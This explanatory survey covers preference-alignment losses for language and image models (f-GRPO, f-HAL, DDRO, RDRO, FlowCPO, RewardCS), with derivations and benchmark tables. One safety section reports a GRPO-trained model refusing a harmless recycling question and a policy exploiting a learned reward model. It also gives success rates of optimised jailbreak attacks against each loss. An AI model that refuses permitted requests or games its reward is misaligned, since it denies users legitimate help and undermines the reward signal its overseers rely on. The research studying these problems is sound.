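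The divergence interpretation adds little here. No response is both above and below average, so the two groups never overlap and their divergence is always at its maximum, however good or bad the policy is. Haldar and colleagues give this maximum as the limit of f(t)/t for large t, but this omits the f(0) term in their own general definition. Their formula would make the reverse KL divergence between the two groups zero, when it is infinite.

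They also prove that, with suitable links and unlimited samples, the ideal f-GRPO policy's average reward rises in each round until it reaches the maximum, and that this policy gives below-average responses no probability. GRPO's ideal policy gives them some, but the difference may be tiny in practice. In the example with 4 correct responses and β = 0.1, GRPO's ideal policy would multiply the odds of a correct response against an incorrect one by about ten billion.

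In the mathematics experiments, Haldar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using three training sets. They tested each model on five benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem. The table shows the percentage of correct attempts for the smaller model after training on LIMR, a set of mathematics problems.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC23 | AIME24 | AIME25 |
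| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21.39 | 25.66 | 27.34 | 5.63 | 2.29 |
| GRPO | 71.67 | 60.60 | 43.28 | 8.54 | 3.13 |
| f-GRPO, KL | 72.34 | 61.59 | 41.72 | 7.71 | 5.00 |
| f-GRPO, Pearson | 72.59 | 61.70 | 45.16 | 10.42 | 3.33 |

The Pearson divergence did best overall in this setting, but it gained at most 1.9 points over GRPO, while GRPO itself added 50 points on GSM8K. f-GRPO had a better average rank than GRPO in 30 of the 36 combinations of two model sizes, three training sets and six divergences. The advantage is consistent but small, and no divergence was best in every setting.

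Safety has no automatic check, so on-policy training has to rely on a learned reward model, which the policy can exploit. After GRPO training, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused even to explain how recycling reduces a carbon footprint. To counter this, Haldar and colleagues combine the two kinds of training in the *f-hybrid alignment loss*, or f-HAL:

L_f-HAL = λ L_FDO + (1 − λ) L_f-GRPO

The first term trains the model on fixed preference data, and the second trains it on new responses scored by the reward model. With the Pearson divergence and λ set to one half, the same small model answered the recycling question and still refused to generate fake credit card numbers.

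The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on compliance–refusal data. AdvBench here includes text that an algorithm optimised to bypass a model's safety training. Utility is the average score on tests of knowledge, instruction following and reasoning.

| Training loss | Separation | AdvBench attacks | SALAD attacks | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 5.77 | 37.20 | 78.90 | 47.89 |
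| KTO | 5.99 | 21.34 | 68.42 | 48.59 |
| FDO, total variation | 13.46 | 11.58 | 39.04 | 47.68 |
| BCO | 8.53 | 14.27 | 44.96 | 48.23 |
| FDO, Jensen–Shannon | 9.14 | 16.66 | 53.96 | 48.12 |
| FDO, KL | 8.29 | 22.10 | 56.50 | 48.77 |
| FDO, Pearson | 17.33 | 0.00 | 16.24 | 48.21 |
| FDO, reverse KL | 14.34 | 1.16 | 8.76 | 47.08 |
| f-HAL, reverse KL | 16.65 | 0.00 | 4.76 | 46.61 |
| GRPO | 4.62 | 62.18 | 66.54 | 44.29 |

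Every single-label loss in the table resisted attacks better than DPO, but the divergence a loss estimates does not closely predict how well it resists them. KTO and the FDO loss for total variation are supposed to estimate the same quantity, yet SALAD attacks succeeded 68 percent of the time against one and 39 percent against the other. The Jensen–Shannon and reverse KL losses share the ideal reward log R, yet the attacks succeeded 54 and 9 percent of the time, respectively.

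A likely reason for the second gap is the size of the updates. The reverse KL loss lowers the probability of every bad response with a constant weight. The Jensen–Shannon loss uses a weight of σ(r), which falls from 0.5 at a reward of 0 to about 0.05 at a reward of −3, so it almost stops suppressing compliance with harmful requests while reverse KL continues.

The KL form of FDO had the lowest average robustness of the six divergences at both model sizes, which counts against the earlier argument for KL. However, the comparison left out KLDO, which differs slightly from this form because it has the free constant. Adding on-policy training raised the combined robustness and utility score for four of the six divergences in the larger model but lowered it for four of the six in the smaller one. The reported averages exclude the rate at which models refuse harmless requests, so excessive refusal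 may partly explain some of the very low attack rates.

### Ranked responses

*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) extends this approach to datasets in which each prompt has several responses ranked from best to worst. With k responses, the method, called f-RPO, draws a good response from rank i with probability proportional to k − i, and then a bad one from a lower rank j with probability proportional to j − i.

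For three responses, the top one has a weight of 2/3 as good and 0 as bad, the middle one has 1/3 as good and 2/9 as bad, and the last one has 0 as good and 7/9 as bad. The loss again combines a weighted average of g(r_θ) with one of f*(g(r_θ)), and with two responses it reduces to the FDO loss. The theorem that the trained policy preserves the ranking has the same gap as before, because it relies on the same step from an exact reward to a proportional policy.

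In the experiments, five models generated responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model scored and ranked the responses. Haldar and colleagues kept only rankings with clear differences in score. They then trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and used GPT-4.1 mini to compare each model's responses with those it gave before this training. PL-DPO extends DPO to rankings, and Mallows-RCPO uses a different statistical model of ranking. The figures are win rates in percent.

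| Method | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PL-DPO | 56.50 | 51.30 | 68.91 | 48.57 |
| Mallows-RCPO | 58.80 | 61.73 | 83.16 | 50.80 |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 70.10 | 69.13 | 88.26 | 51.18 |
| f-RPO, total variation | 81.24 | 65.84 | 94.84 | 55.27 |

The gains over the other ranking methods are large for the smaller models and modest for Llama 8B, and they depend on the divergence. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, Haldar and colleagues measured how well each trained model's probabilities reproduced the target ranking, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect match. Reverse KL scored highest of the six divergences at 0.165. Total variation, which was ranked below KL in the 2025 argument for its lack of sensitivity, came second at 0.149. KL scored lowest at 0.093, below both PL-DPO at 0.113 and ordinary DPO on pairs at 0.100.

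## DDRO: estimating the ratio of good to bad responses directly

The ideal reward for an f-divergence loss depends on the density ratio between good and bad responses. A policy usually can't match this reward because the policy's probabilities must sum to one. Direct Density Ratio Optimization (DDRO) avoids this problem by assuming a link between the reference model and the two kinds of response. Under that assumption, the distribution of good responses, p⁺, is the one policy that matches the density ratio exactly.

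Higuchi and Suzuki designed DDRO to work without a model of how people choose. DPO relies on the Bradley–Terry model and KTO on prospect theory. If the assumed model is wrong, more data may only bring the policy closer to the wrong result. A method is *statistically consistent* if its result approaches the true distribution as the data grows. For DDRO, the true distribution is p⁺, which depends on who labeled the data.

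A cycle is the standard example of preferences that the Bradley–Terry model can't represent. Suppose raters prefer y_a to y_b, y_b to y_c and y_c to y_a, each with probability 70 percent. The reward would have to fall by the same amount at every step and still return to its starting value, so the best fit gives all three responses the same reward. DDRO needs no model of choice because its data contain no comparisons, but it doesn't capture the cycle either. If the three pairs are equally common and we label the preferred response in each pair good and the other bad, each response is good half the time. For a reference model that produces the three equally often, both DPO and DDRO would leave the probabilities unchanged.

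### Linking the ratio to the reference model

DDRO assumes that the reference model is a mixture of the good and bad distributions:

π_ref(y|x) = t p⁺(y|x) + (1 − t) p⁻(y|x)

This holds for a prompt if the reference model writes the responses and people label each one good or bad. Then t is the share of the model's responses they label good, and p⁺(y|x) is π_ref(y|x) times the probability that they label y good, divided by t.

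Take one prompt with three possible responses. The share t is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.6, which gives these distributions:

| Response | π_ref | Chance of a good label | p⁺ | p⁻ | g = p⁻/p⁺ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| y₁ | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.667 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| y₂ | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 2.25 |
| y₃ | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.133 | 0.3 | 2.25 |

DDRO estimates the ratio g = p⁻/p⁺, which is low for good responses. Dividing the mixture equation by p⁺ and solving for g gives

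g = ( π_ref/p⁺ − t ) / (1 − t)

For y₁ this is (0.75 − 0.6)/0.4 = 0.375, as in the table. DDRO then replaces the unknown p⁺ with the policy:

g_θ = ( π_ref/π_θ − t ) / (1 − t)

Before training, g_θ is 1 for every response. Its value for a response falls as the policy makes that response more probable, and it equals g everywhere exactly when the policy equals p⁺.

### The Bregman divergence loss

Training has to bring g_θ close to g without knowing g. The *Bregman divergence* between two numbers u and v uses a convex function f and measures how far f(u) lies above the straight line that touches f at v:

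B_f(u ‖ v) = f(u) − f(v) − f′(v)(u − v)

With f(u) = u², for example, this is the squared difference (u − v)². DDRO averages B_f(g ‖ g_θ) over the good responses. The term f(g) does not depend on the policy, so we can drop it. The unknown g then remains only in −E⁺ g f′(g_θ). Since p⁺ times g is p⁻, weighting good responses by g gives the average over bad ones, and this term becomes −E⁻ f′(g_θ). The loss is

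L = E⁺( g_θ f′(g_θ) − f(g_θ) ) − E⁻ f′(g_θ)

Both averages need only single labelled responses. But the last step requires the good and bad records to have the same mix of prompts, and DDRO does not correct for a mismatch.

The logistic case uses f(u) = u log u − (1 + u) log(1 + u). Its slope is f′(u) = log( u/(1 + u) ), so u f′(u) − f(u) simplifies to log(1 + u), and the loss becomes

L = E⁺ log(1 + g_θ) + E⁻ log(1 + 1/g_θ)

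This is again the loss for classifying responses as good or bad. If good and bad labels are equally common, a response with ratio g is good with probability 1/(1 + g). BCO computes this probability as σ(r_θ − δ), while DDRO computes it as 1/(1 + g_θ).

In the example, the loss is 1.386 before training and 1.206 when the policy equals p⁺. If further training gives the three responses probabilities of 0.8, 0.12 and 0.08, the loss rises to 1.475, so DDRO has a definite stopping point, which KTO lacks.

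### What the consistency theorem proves

Higuchi and Suzuki prove that the policy minimising the loss on N good and M bad records approaches p⁺ as both numbers grow. Their bound on the average squared difference between the policy's probabilities and those of p⁺ shrinks in proportion to 1/√N + 1/√M, so quadrupling both N and M halves the bound.

The theorem requires the mixture assumption, independent records, a prompt distribution shared by the good and bad records, and a network that can represent p⁺. It also assumes that training finds the minimum of the loss above, with no penalty for moving away from the reference model. For the logistic loss, the argument also requires the ratio to stay between two fixed positive numbers. A response that never gets a bad label breaks this condition because its ratio is zero.

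Even when the conditions hold, developers can't use the bound in practice to estimate how much data they need. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, which proposes a successor to DDRO called RDRO, restates the bound and shows that it contains the factor 1/m², where m is the smallest probability that p⁺ gives to any response it can produce. If p⁺ can produce a response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, that response has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so 1/m² is at least 10⁶⁰.

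### One share for all prompts

The loss uses the same t for every prompt, although a model answers some prompts well and others badly. If t is wrong for a prompt, no policy can match g exactly, and the best reachable policy moves too far or not far enough. For the prompt in the example, where the true share is 0.6, the loss is lowest at these probabilities of y₁:

| Value of t in the loss | Probability of y₁ |
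| --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.761 |
| 0.6 | 0.667 |
| 0.9 | 0.535 |

All three values raise the probability of y₁ from its starting point of 0.5, so a moderate error in t changes the size of the update rather than its direction.

The error matters most on hard prompts. Suppose the reference model solves a programming problem correctly 10 percent of the time. All of p⁺ lies on correct solutions, so their total probability should rise tenfold, to 100 percent. But the loss is defined only while g_θ is positive, which keeps every response's probability below 1/t times its reference value. If t is 0.6, the total probability of correct solutions can reach at most 16.7 percent.

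Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, use the same mixture equation with a separate share for each question. Their method has the model write several answers to a mathematics question, checks them automatically and takes the fraction of correct ones as the share, t_x. It raises the log probability of correct answers and trains on each incorrect one with the loss

−log( (1 − t_x π_θ/π_ref) / (1 − t_x) )

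The expression inside the logarithm is the answer's probability under the implied bad distribution divided by its probability under the reference model. Training could make this ratio negative, so NFT keeps it above a small positive minimum. NFT also skips questions whose answers are all correct or all incorrect. After each round, the new model becomes the reference model, so the limit applies to each round but not to the final result. In the three-response example, repeating the exact update would raise the probability of y₁ to 0.667, then 0.8, then 0.889.

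On Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, NFT matched or beat GRPO at mathematics. However, it needs several answers per question to estimate the share that are correct, and user feedback rarely provides them. The RDRO paper suggests using a small model to predict this share from the prompt, but does not test the idea.

### A softer target than DPO's

p⁺ is a modest target even with the correct share for every prompt. It multiplies each response's reference probability by its chance of a good label divided by t. In the example, this factor is 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 for y₁, and even a response that everyone likes would get only 1/0.6 = 1.67. p⁺ raises the share of good responses from the reference model's 60 percent to 66.7 percent, while a policy that always chose y₁ would reach 80 percent.

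DPO can favor y₁ much more strongly than DDRO does. Suppose we label the responses in each pair from this example independently and keep the pairs in which exactly one response is good. Then y₁ beats y₂ by odds of 0.8 × 0.6 to 0.2 × 0.4, or 6 to 1. With β at 1, DPO multiplies the odds of y₁ by 6, which gives it a probability of 0.857. A smaller β can multiply them by far more. DDRO's target only doubles the odds, which DPO would do with β at about 2.6. A developer who wants varied responses may prefer DDRO's softer target, but DDRO has no β for making it sharper.

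The limit of 1/t applies to whole responses, so a long response can reach it through small increases in each token's probability. With t at 0.6, a 200-token response reaches the limit if each token becomes 0.26 percent more probable.

The reference model may also not be a mixture of p⁺ and p⁻ if other models wrote some of the responses, for example if a stronger chatbot supplied the good ones. Suppose p⁺ still gives y₁ a probability of 0.667, but the reference model gives it only 0.1. With t at 0.6, the policy cannot give y₁ a probability above 0.167, so it cannot match p⁺ however much data there is.

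### Gradient spikes and how DDRO suppresses them

The same limit makes the original loss unstable. The loss for a bad response is log(1 + 1/g_θ), and g_θ falls to zero as the policy's probability for that response approaches π_ref/t. With t at 0.6, the loss pushes down the log probability of a bad response with a weight of 1.25 at the start of training. The weight rises to 23.5 when the response is 1.6 times as probable as under the reference model, and to about 250 at 1.66 times. Beyond 1.67 times, g_θ is negative and the loss is undefined.

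To prevent such spikes, Higuchi and Suzuki apply S(u) = log σ(u) to each record's loss. At 1.6 times the reference probability, this reduces the weight from 23.5 to 1.3. They also define a KL penalty for diverging from the reference model, but exclude it from the gradient for stability, so it doesn't affect the updates.

The consistency theorem does not cover the loss with S, as the RDRO paper points out, and the three-response example shows that the change is substantial. The new loss is −0.909 when the policy equals p⁺, but it reaches its minimum of −0.971 when the policy gives the responses probabilities of 0.833, 0.1 and 0.067, which puts y₁ exactly at the limit of π_ref/t. S flattens large losses, so being very wrong about the occasional bad label on y₁ adds little to the loss. With more data, full training would bring the policy closer to this distribution instead of p⁺. DDRO as actually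 trained is therefore not statistically consistent, although a short run may end far from either distribution.

S also reduces the influence of good responses that have become improbable. If a good response has fallen to 5 percent of its reference probability, S divides the response's weight by about 50. KTO's flat curve has a similar effect and the same risk of underfitting.

RDRO avoids the spikes without S by estimating p⁺/π_ref instead of p⁻/p⁺. Under the mixture assumption, this ratio can never exceed 1/t. With ρ as the log ratio log(π_θ/π_ref), the loss is

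L_RDRO = E⁺( (1 + t) log(1 + e^ρ) − ρ ) + E⁻ (1 − t) log(1 + e^ρ)

A good response moves up with weight 1 − (1 + t)σ(ρ), which is zero at the limit of 1/t and negative beyond it. A bad response moves down with weight (1 − t)σ(ρ). Neither weight can exceed 1 in magnitude. The minimum in the example is again p⁺.

RDRO is consistent under the mixture assumption, and its bound does not contain the factor 1/m². But that bound is also on squared differences between probabilities, which are tiny for long responses whether or not the policy is close to p⁺. RDRO also keeps DDRO's single share and its limit on how far a response's probability can rise.

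### Experiments with DDRO and RDRO

Higuchi and Suzuki trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters and LLaMA 7B, and tested them on five benchmarks. They compared DDRO with KTO and BCO on unpaired data from UltraFeedback, and with DPO on paired data, splitting the pairs for DDRO. They summarise DDRO's results as better than those of existing methods.

The RDRO paper repeated the comparison with KTO on newer models that had already learned to follow instructions. One dataset had a single response per prompt, with 6,088 good and 9,644 bad records. The other consisted of 6,750 pairs split into separate records. DPO and SimPO, a paired method that needs no reference model, used the original pairs. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval, averaged over three runs.

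| Data and method | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One response per prompt, KTO | 5.2 | 7.9 | 9.9 | 9.3 |
| One response per prompt, DDRO | 5.4 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 15.7 |
| One response per prompt, RDRO | 5.6 | 8.9 | 12.6 | 17.3 |
| Split pairs, KTO | 5.3 | 8.2 | 12.8 | 13.9 |
| Split pairs, DDRO | 5.2 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 17.3 |
| Split pairs, RDRO | 5.3 | 8.8 | 12.7 | 17.1 |
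| Pairs, DPO | 7.1 | 12.4 | 10.1 | 16.0 |
| Pairs, SimPO | 6.6 | 12.6 | 9.8 | 15.9 |

DDRO clearly beats KTO in three of the eight comparisons, and the two are within about 0.3 points in the other five. The largest gap, for Llama 8B with one response per prompt, may partly reflect a failed KTO run. KTO scored 19.0 percent on BBH in that setting, compared with 66.8 percent for the same model on split pairs. All the methods used the same low learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷, which may not have suited KTO.

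RDRO beats DDRO only on the data with one response per prompt. On split pairs the two perform about equally, which is another sign that split pairs are an easy test. In these comparisons, t was set to the fraction of good records, which was 0.39 with one response per prompt and 0.5 for split pairs. With one response per prompt, RDRO also beat DDRO at every other value of t tested, so a precise estimate of that fraction does not seem essential.

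How the method compares with paired training depends on the model family. The paired methods DPO and SimPO did clearly better on both Qwen models, by almost 4 points at 3 billion parameters, but worse on both Llama models. The RDRO paper describes its method as competitive with paired training on larger models, but size cannot explain the difference, because paired training did better on Qwen 3B and worse on Llama 3B.

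The training records also show that small gradients do not keep a model close to its starting point. On Llama 8B, DDRO had smaller gradients than RDRO but moved the log ratios of both good and bad responses much further from zero.

### FlowCPO: good and bad targets for image models

*Flow models* generate images by moving random noise step by step towards a finished picture. At each step, a network predicts a velocity, which is the direction and speed of the change. *FlowCPO* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) defines good and bad targets for these models much as DDRO does. The good target is the distribution of the reference model's images that people like, and the bad target is the distribution of those they don't. The reference model is therefore again a mixture of the two, and the share of each may differ between prompts.

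FlowCPO trains one network, v_θ, and computes two velocities from it:

v⁺ = (1 − β) v_old + β v_θ

v⁻ = (1 + β) v_old − β v_θ

Here v_old is a slowly updated average of earlier versions of the network, and β sets how far the two velocities lie from it. If v_old is 1, v_θ is 1.2 and β is 0.5, then v⁺ is 1.1 and v⁻ is 0.9. The loss is the squared error of v⁺ on good images plus λ times the squared error of v⁻ on bad images. Because v⁻ is a mirrored version of the network, fitting it to the bad images pushes v_θ the other way.

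The simplified form of FlowDPO, a paired method for flow models, subtracts the error on bad images, so training can lower the loss without limit by increasing that error. FlowCPO's loss cannot fall below zero. Han and colleagues prove that this loss bounds the sum of the KL divergences from the two targets, up to a constant and under regularity conditions.

They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with two kinds of fixed data, pairs of images from a frozen copy of the same model and a public dataset of images from other models. With the model's own images, they trained a separate model for each skill. GenEval tests whether images contain the objects and relations in the prompt, the text score measures how well the model renders writing, and ImageReward is a learned score for human preference. All scores use a guidance setting of 3.0, which controls how strongly the model follows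 the prompt.

| Data and training | GenEval | Text | ImageReward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Own images, good ones only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 1.06 |
| Own images, FlowDPO | 0.81 | 0.74 | 1.04 |
| Own images, FlowCPO | 0.84 | 0.87 | 1.25 |
| Other models' images, good ones only | 0.67 | 0.53 | 1.05 |
| Other models' images, FlowDPO | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| Other models' images, FlowCPO | 0.69 | 0.49 | 1.00 |

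FlowCPO scored best on all three measures when trained on the model's own images. With other models' images, training on only the good images scored higher on two of the three. Raising β from 0.5 to 1 lifted FlowCPO's text score to 0.56, but the simpler method still scored higher on ImageReward. The mixture assumption would lead us to expect this, because images from other models are not samples from the reference model's good and bad halves, but Han and colleagues do not isolate this cause.

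In a separate test on GenEval, training on good images alone scored 0.72 and FlowCPO scored 0.84. Subtracting the error on bad images with full weight scored 0.70 and reduced ImageReward to −0.28. The mirrored velocity therefore made the bad images useful, but both ways of using them failed when they had ten times the weight of the good ones. FlowCPO's loss can be computed on good and bad images from different prompts, but the experiments used only pairs.

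### Bregman preference optimization

Matching a ratio does not require unpaired data. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, apply Bregman divergences to ordinary preference pairs. Their target is the chance that y⁻ beats y⁺ divided by the chance that y⁺ beats y⁻. The policy's estimate of this ratio is

q_θ = e^( r_θ(x,y⁻) − r_θ(x,y⁺) )

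If raters prefer y⁺ by 6 to 1, the target is 1/6, and the policy matches it when the implicit rewards differ by log 6 = 1.79. Swapping the two responses turns q_θ into 1/q_θ, so the same pairs supply everything the loss needs:

L = E( q_θ f′(q_θ) − f(q_θ) − f′(1/q_θ) )

With the logistic f from DDRO, the loss is 2 log(1 + q_θ), twice the DPO loss. Every other valid f gives the same optimal policy as DPO, so this method needs no mixture assumption and no share t. It also has no limit of 1/t, and a smaller β still makes the target sharper. But like DPO, it needs two responses to the same prompt.

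The choice of f determines how much weight each pair gets during training. DPO's weight on a pair is q_θ/(1 + q_θ), up to a factor of β, and never exceeds 1. With f(u) = u log u − u, the weight is 1 + q_θ, so a pair that the policy ranks badly wrong, with q_θ at 20, has a weight of 21 instead of 0.95. Kim and colleagues propose a family of functions with adjustable weights. In dialogue experiments with Pythia 2.8B, it improved both win rate and response variety over DPO. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, their method reached a length-adjusted win rate of 55.9 percent against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, which they describe as the best result for a model of that type at the time.

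## RewardCS: a reward model for 3D shapes trained without pairs

RewardCS is a separate reward model, whereas KTO, BCO and DDRO train a policy directly. Zou, Xia and colleagues (2026) built it in *DreamCS* to judge 3D objects generated from text prompts, such as a blue jay standing on a basket of macarons. They trained it on single objects with quality ratings instead of on comparisons between two objects for the same prompt.

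### Faults that flat images hide

3D training data are scarce, so many text-to-3D generators rely on image generators. In *score distillation*, which DreamFusion uses, a program starts with a rough 3D object and renders it from a random viewpoint. It uses an image diffusion model to determine how the picture should change to fit the prompt, then adjusts the object accordingly. It repeats the rendering and adjustment thousands of times. A picture of a dog's face fits the prompt "a dog" whatever the viewpoint, so the program may put a face on each side of the head. Researchers call this the *Janus problem*, after the Roman god with two faces.

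Earlier attempts to add human preferences also judged objects from rendered images. *DreamReward* collected 25,000 expert comparisons and used them to train Reward3D, a reward model that scores an object from several rendered views. DreamDPO adapts DPO to score distillation. According to *Preference Score Distillation* (Leng, Tu and colleagues, 2026), it makes its own pairs by adding different noise to a rendering and ranking them with an existing image reward model.

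Zou and colleagues object to training 3D reward models on paired comparisons and to computing rewards from rendered pictures. To collect a comparison, someone must generate several objects for one prompt, render each from several sides and have people choose, and few of the resulting pairs differ clearly in quality. A reward computed from pictures can also favour an object that looks right from most angles but is broken from the others. These problems are separate, since a reward model could learn from pairs of 3D shapes or from single ratings of pictures. RewardCS changes both the input and the type of feedback, which makes its results harder to interpret.

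### Rating 30,000 meshes

A *mesh* represents the surface of an object as a net of small triangles. The dataset, 3D-MeshPref, contains more than 30,000 meshes, each with a text prompt and a score from 0 to 5. About two thirds come from two public collections: ABO, which covers household objects, and Objaverse, which covers more than 21,000 categories. Zou and colleagues converted these objects to meshes of at most 16,384 triangles and removed the poor conversions. The other 10,000 or so are half-finished objects from early in score distillation. They included these because the reward model would later have to score such objects.

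Llama-Mesh, a language model adapted to work with meshes, rated each mesh on how well it matched the prompt, how plausible its structure was and how complete its geometry was. The mesh's score is the average of these three ratings over three separate runs. Llama-Mesh tended to score meshes too high, so people rescored every mesh it had scored above 2.0. They did not rescore the others, so a sound mesh that Llama-Mesh badly underrated stayed in the data as a bad one.

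Meshes with a final score of 4.0 or more count as good, and those with 3.5 or less count as bad. Meshes that score in between are left out as doubtful. Of the rest, 47 percent are good and 53 percent are bad.

To check Llama-Mesh, Zou and colleagues built 300 pairs of meshes in which people had verified the better one, and Llama-Mesh ranked 93.6 percent of the pairs correctly. This is good evidence that its scores can separate clearly better meshes from clearly worse ones. It is weaker evidence that a score of 4.0 means the same quality for a chair as for a dragon, which matters more when good and bad examples come from different prompts.

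Training RewardCS without pairs still took human work. A mesh could enter the good group only after a person had rescored it, so people rated at least 14,000 meshes on three criteria each. This may be less work than collecting comparisons, because nobody has to generate a second mesh to compare with each one. But Zou and colleagues do not measure the difference, and 25,000 expert comparisons already existed for Reward3D.

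### Predicting scores and separating groups

In RewardCS, an encoder turns a mesh and its prompt into an embedding, and a small network, the *score head*, turns the embedding into a single number.

The encoder divides the mesh into 256 patches of 64 triangles and describes each triangle by ten numbers, such as its area and angles. MeshMAE, a network already trained on 3D shapes, processes the patches, and a frozen text encoder processes the prompt. Another layer then combines the two outputs by relating each part of the mesh to the words of the prompt. The resulting embedding has 128 numbers. It contains no information about colour or texture, because no available mesh encoder handled these together with detailed geometry.

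The loss has two terms:

L = L_MSE − λ D̂_CS

L_MSE is the average squared difference between the predicted score and the score in the dataset. For example, if RewardCS predicts 3.0 for a mesh with a score of 4.5, the squared difference is 2.25. D̂_CS estimates how different the embeddings of good meshes are from those of bad ones, and λ sets the weight of this difference. Because of the minus sign, minimizing the loss favors a larger difference.

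The squared error alone would allow learning without pairs, since it needs only one mesh and one score at a time. It also uses more information than KTO or BCO, because it distinguishes a score of 0.5 from one of 3.4 even though both meshes are bad. The new element is the separation term. The f-divergence losses for language models also separate good responses from bad ones, but they do so through the reward, whereas RewardCS separates the embeddings before the score head turns them into rewards.

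### The Cauchy–Schwarz divergence

For two distributions p and q, the divergence is

D_CS(p, q) = −log( (∫ p q)² / ( ∫ p² · ∫ q² ) )

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the fraction is never greater than 1, and it equals 1 only when p and q are the same. The divergence is therefore zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise, and it grows without limit as the overlap between them disappears. For the distributions from the earlier KL example, (0.75, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), the sum of the products is 0.5 and the sums of the squares are 0.625 and 0.5, so the divergence is −log(0.25/0.3125) = 0.223. Unlike the KL divergence, it doesn't change when p and q are swapped.

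Embeddings are points in a continuous space, and no two meshes have exactly the same one. To estimate a distribution from such points, statisticians use *kernel density estimation*, which replaces each point with a small smooth bump and averages the bumps. A common choice for the bump is the Gaussian kernel:

κ(x, y) = exp( −‖x − y‖² / (2σ²) )

It equals 1 when x and y coincide and falls towards zero as they move apart, at a rate set by the width σ.

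Most divergences have no exact formula for such averages of bumps, because they contain the logarithm of a sum inside an integral. The Cauchy–Schwarz divergence avoids this, as *Kernel Density Estimation for Multiclass Quantification* (2024) explains, since it takes logarithms only after integrating. With m good embeddings x and n bad embeddings y, the estimate needs only averages of κ over pairs of points:

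D̂_CS = log( (1/m²) Σ κ(x_i, x_j) ) + log( (1/n²) Σ κ(y_i, y_j) ) − 2 log( (1/(mn)) Σ κ(x_i, y_j) )

*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) shows that the constants from the integration cancel and that the resulting change in the kernel's width can be treated as part of the choice of σ.

Zou and colleagues also print 1/m² in the second term, but it should be 1/n² because that term is an average over the n bad embeddings. When the groups differ in size, the slip would shift the loss by 2 log(n/m). This would not affect training, because the shift does not depend on the embeddings and so has no gradient.

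Suppose the embeddings are single numbers, with good meshes at 0 and 1, bad meshes at 3 and 4, and σ equal to 1.

| Average of κ | Calculation | Value | Logarithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good with good | (1 + 1 + 0.607 + 0.607)/4 | 0.803 | −0.219 |
| Bad with bad | (1 + 1 + 0.607 + 0.607)/4 | 0.803 | −0.219 |
| Good with bad | (0.0111 + 0.0003 + 0.1353 + 0.0111)/4 | 0.0395 | −3.232 |

The estimate is −0.219 − 0.219 + 6.464 = 6.03. If the bad meshes were at 1 and 2 instead, the groups would overlap and the estimate would be 0.63.

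The formula allows different numbers of good and bad meshes, and it doesn't require pairing meshes generated from the same prompt. In training, each estimate uses a batch of 256 meshes in total.

### What the separation term cannot learn

If the labels in the example are swapped, so that the good meshes are at 3 and 4 and the bad ones at 0 and 1, the estimate is still 6.03. The divergence measures how far apart the groups are, regardless of which is better. The score head also receives no gradient from this term, because the estimate uses only the head's input. RewardCS therefore learns from the graded scores alone that good meshes should have high rewards. If the data had good and bad labels but no scores, the loss would have to use the labels differently, for example as targets of 1 and 0 for the head.

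The first two logarithms in the estimate are highest when all the embeddings in a group coincide. If both good meshes were at 0.5 and both bad ones at 3.5, the estimate would rise from 6.03 to 9, although the centres of the groups would be no further apart. The term therefore pulls together good meshes of different objects, and it pulls a mesh scored 4.1 towards one scored 4.9. The model has to keep those two scores distinguishable to reduce the squared error.

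Training can also keep lowering the loss by pushing the groups further apart, unless the network limits the size of its embeddings. For example, moving the bad meshes from 3 and 4 to 13 and 14 would raise the estimate to about 146. The choice of λ therefore matters a great deal.

Prompt mismatch is another risk, because the encoder receives the prompt's words and could increase the divergence by separating topics. The squared error would partly counteract this, since a badly made chair has a low score even if most furniture scores well. But RewardCS has no equivalent of BCO's prompt weight.

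### The equivalence theorem

Zou and colleagues prove what they call the "asymptotic equivalence" of paired and unpaired training. The theorem relies on another way of writing the estimate. With a Gaussian kernel, every embedding corresponds to a vector in a space of infinitely many dimensions, and κ(x, y) is the inner product of two such vectors. If μ⁺ is the average vector of the good meshes and μ⁻ that of the bad ones, then

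D̂_CS = −2 log cos(μ⁺, μ⁻)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between them. In the example it is 0.0395/0.803 = 0.049, which again gives 6.03.

The theorem compares this estimate on two datasets. In the paired one, each prompt has a good and a bad mesh. In the unpaired one, the good and bad meshes have separate prompts, drawn independently from the same distribution. The difference between the two estimates is at most

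C (1/√m + 1/√n)

for some constant C, so it disappears as the samples grow. The proof applies the law of large numbers. In both datasets, the average vector of the good meshes approaches the same limit, and so does that of the bad meshes, so the angle between them must approach the same limit too.

This is true, but the paired side of the comparison never uses the pairing, so shuffling which good mesh goes with which bad one would not change the estimate. The theorem compares split pairs with separately collected labels, and shows that two large samples from the same distributions have similar averages. The same argument would work for the BCO loss at fixed model parameters, or for almost any smooth function of one average over good records and one over bad ones.

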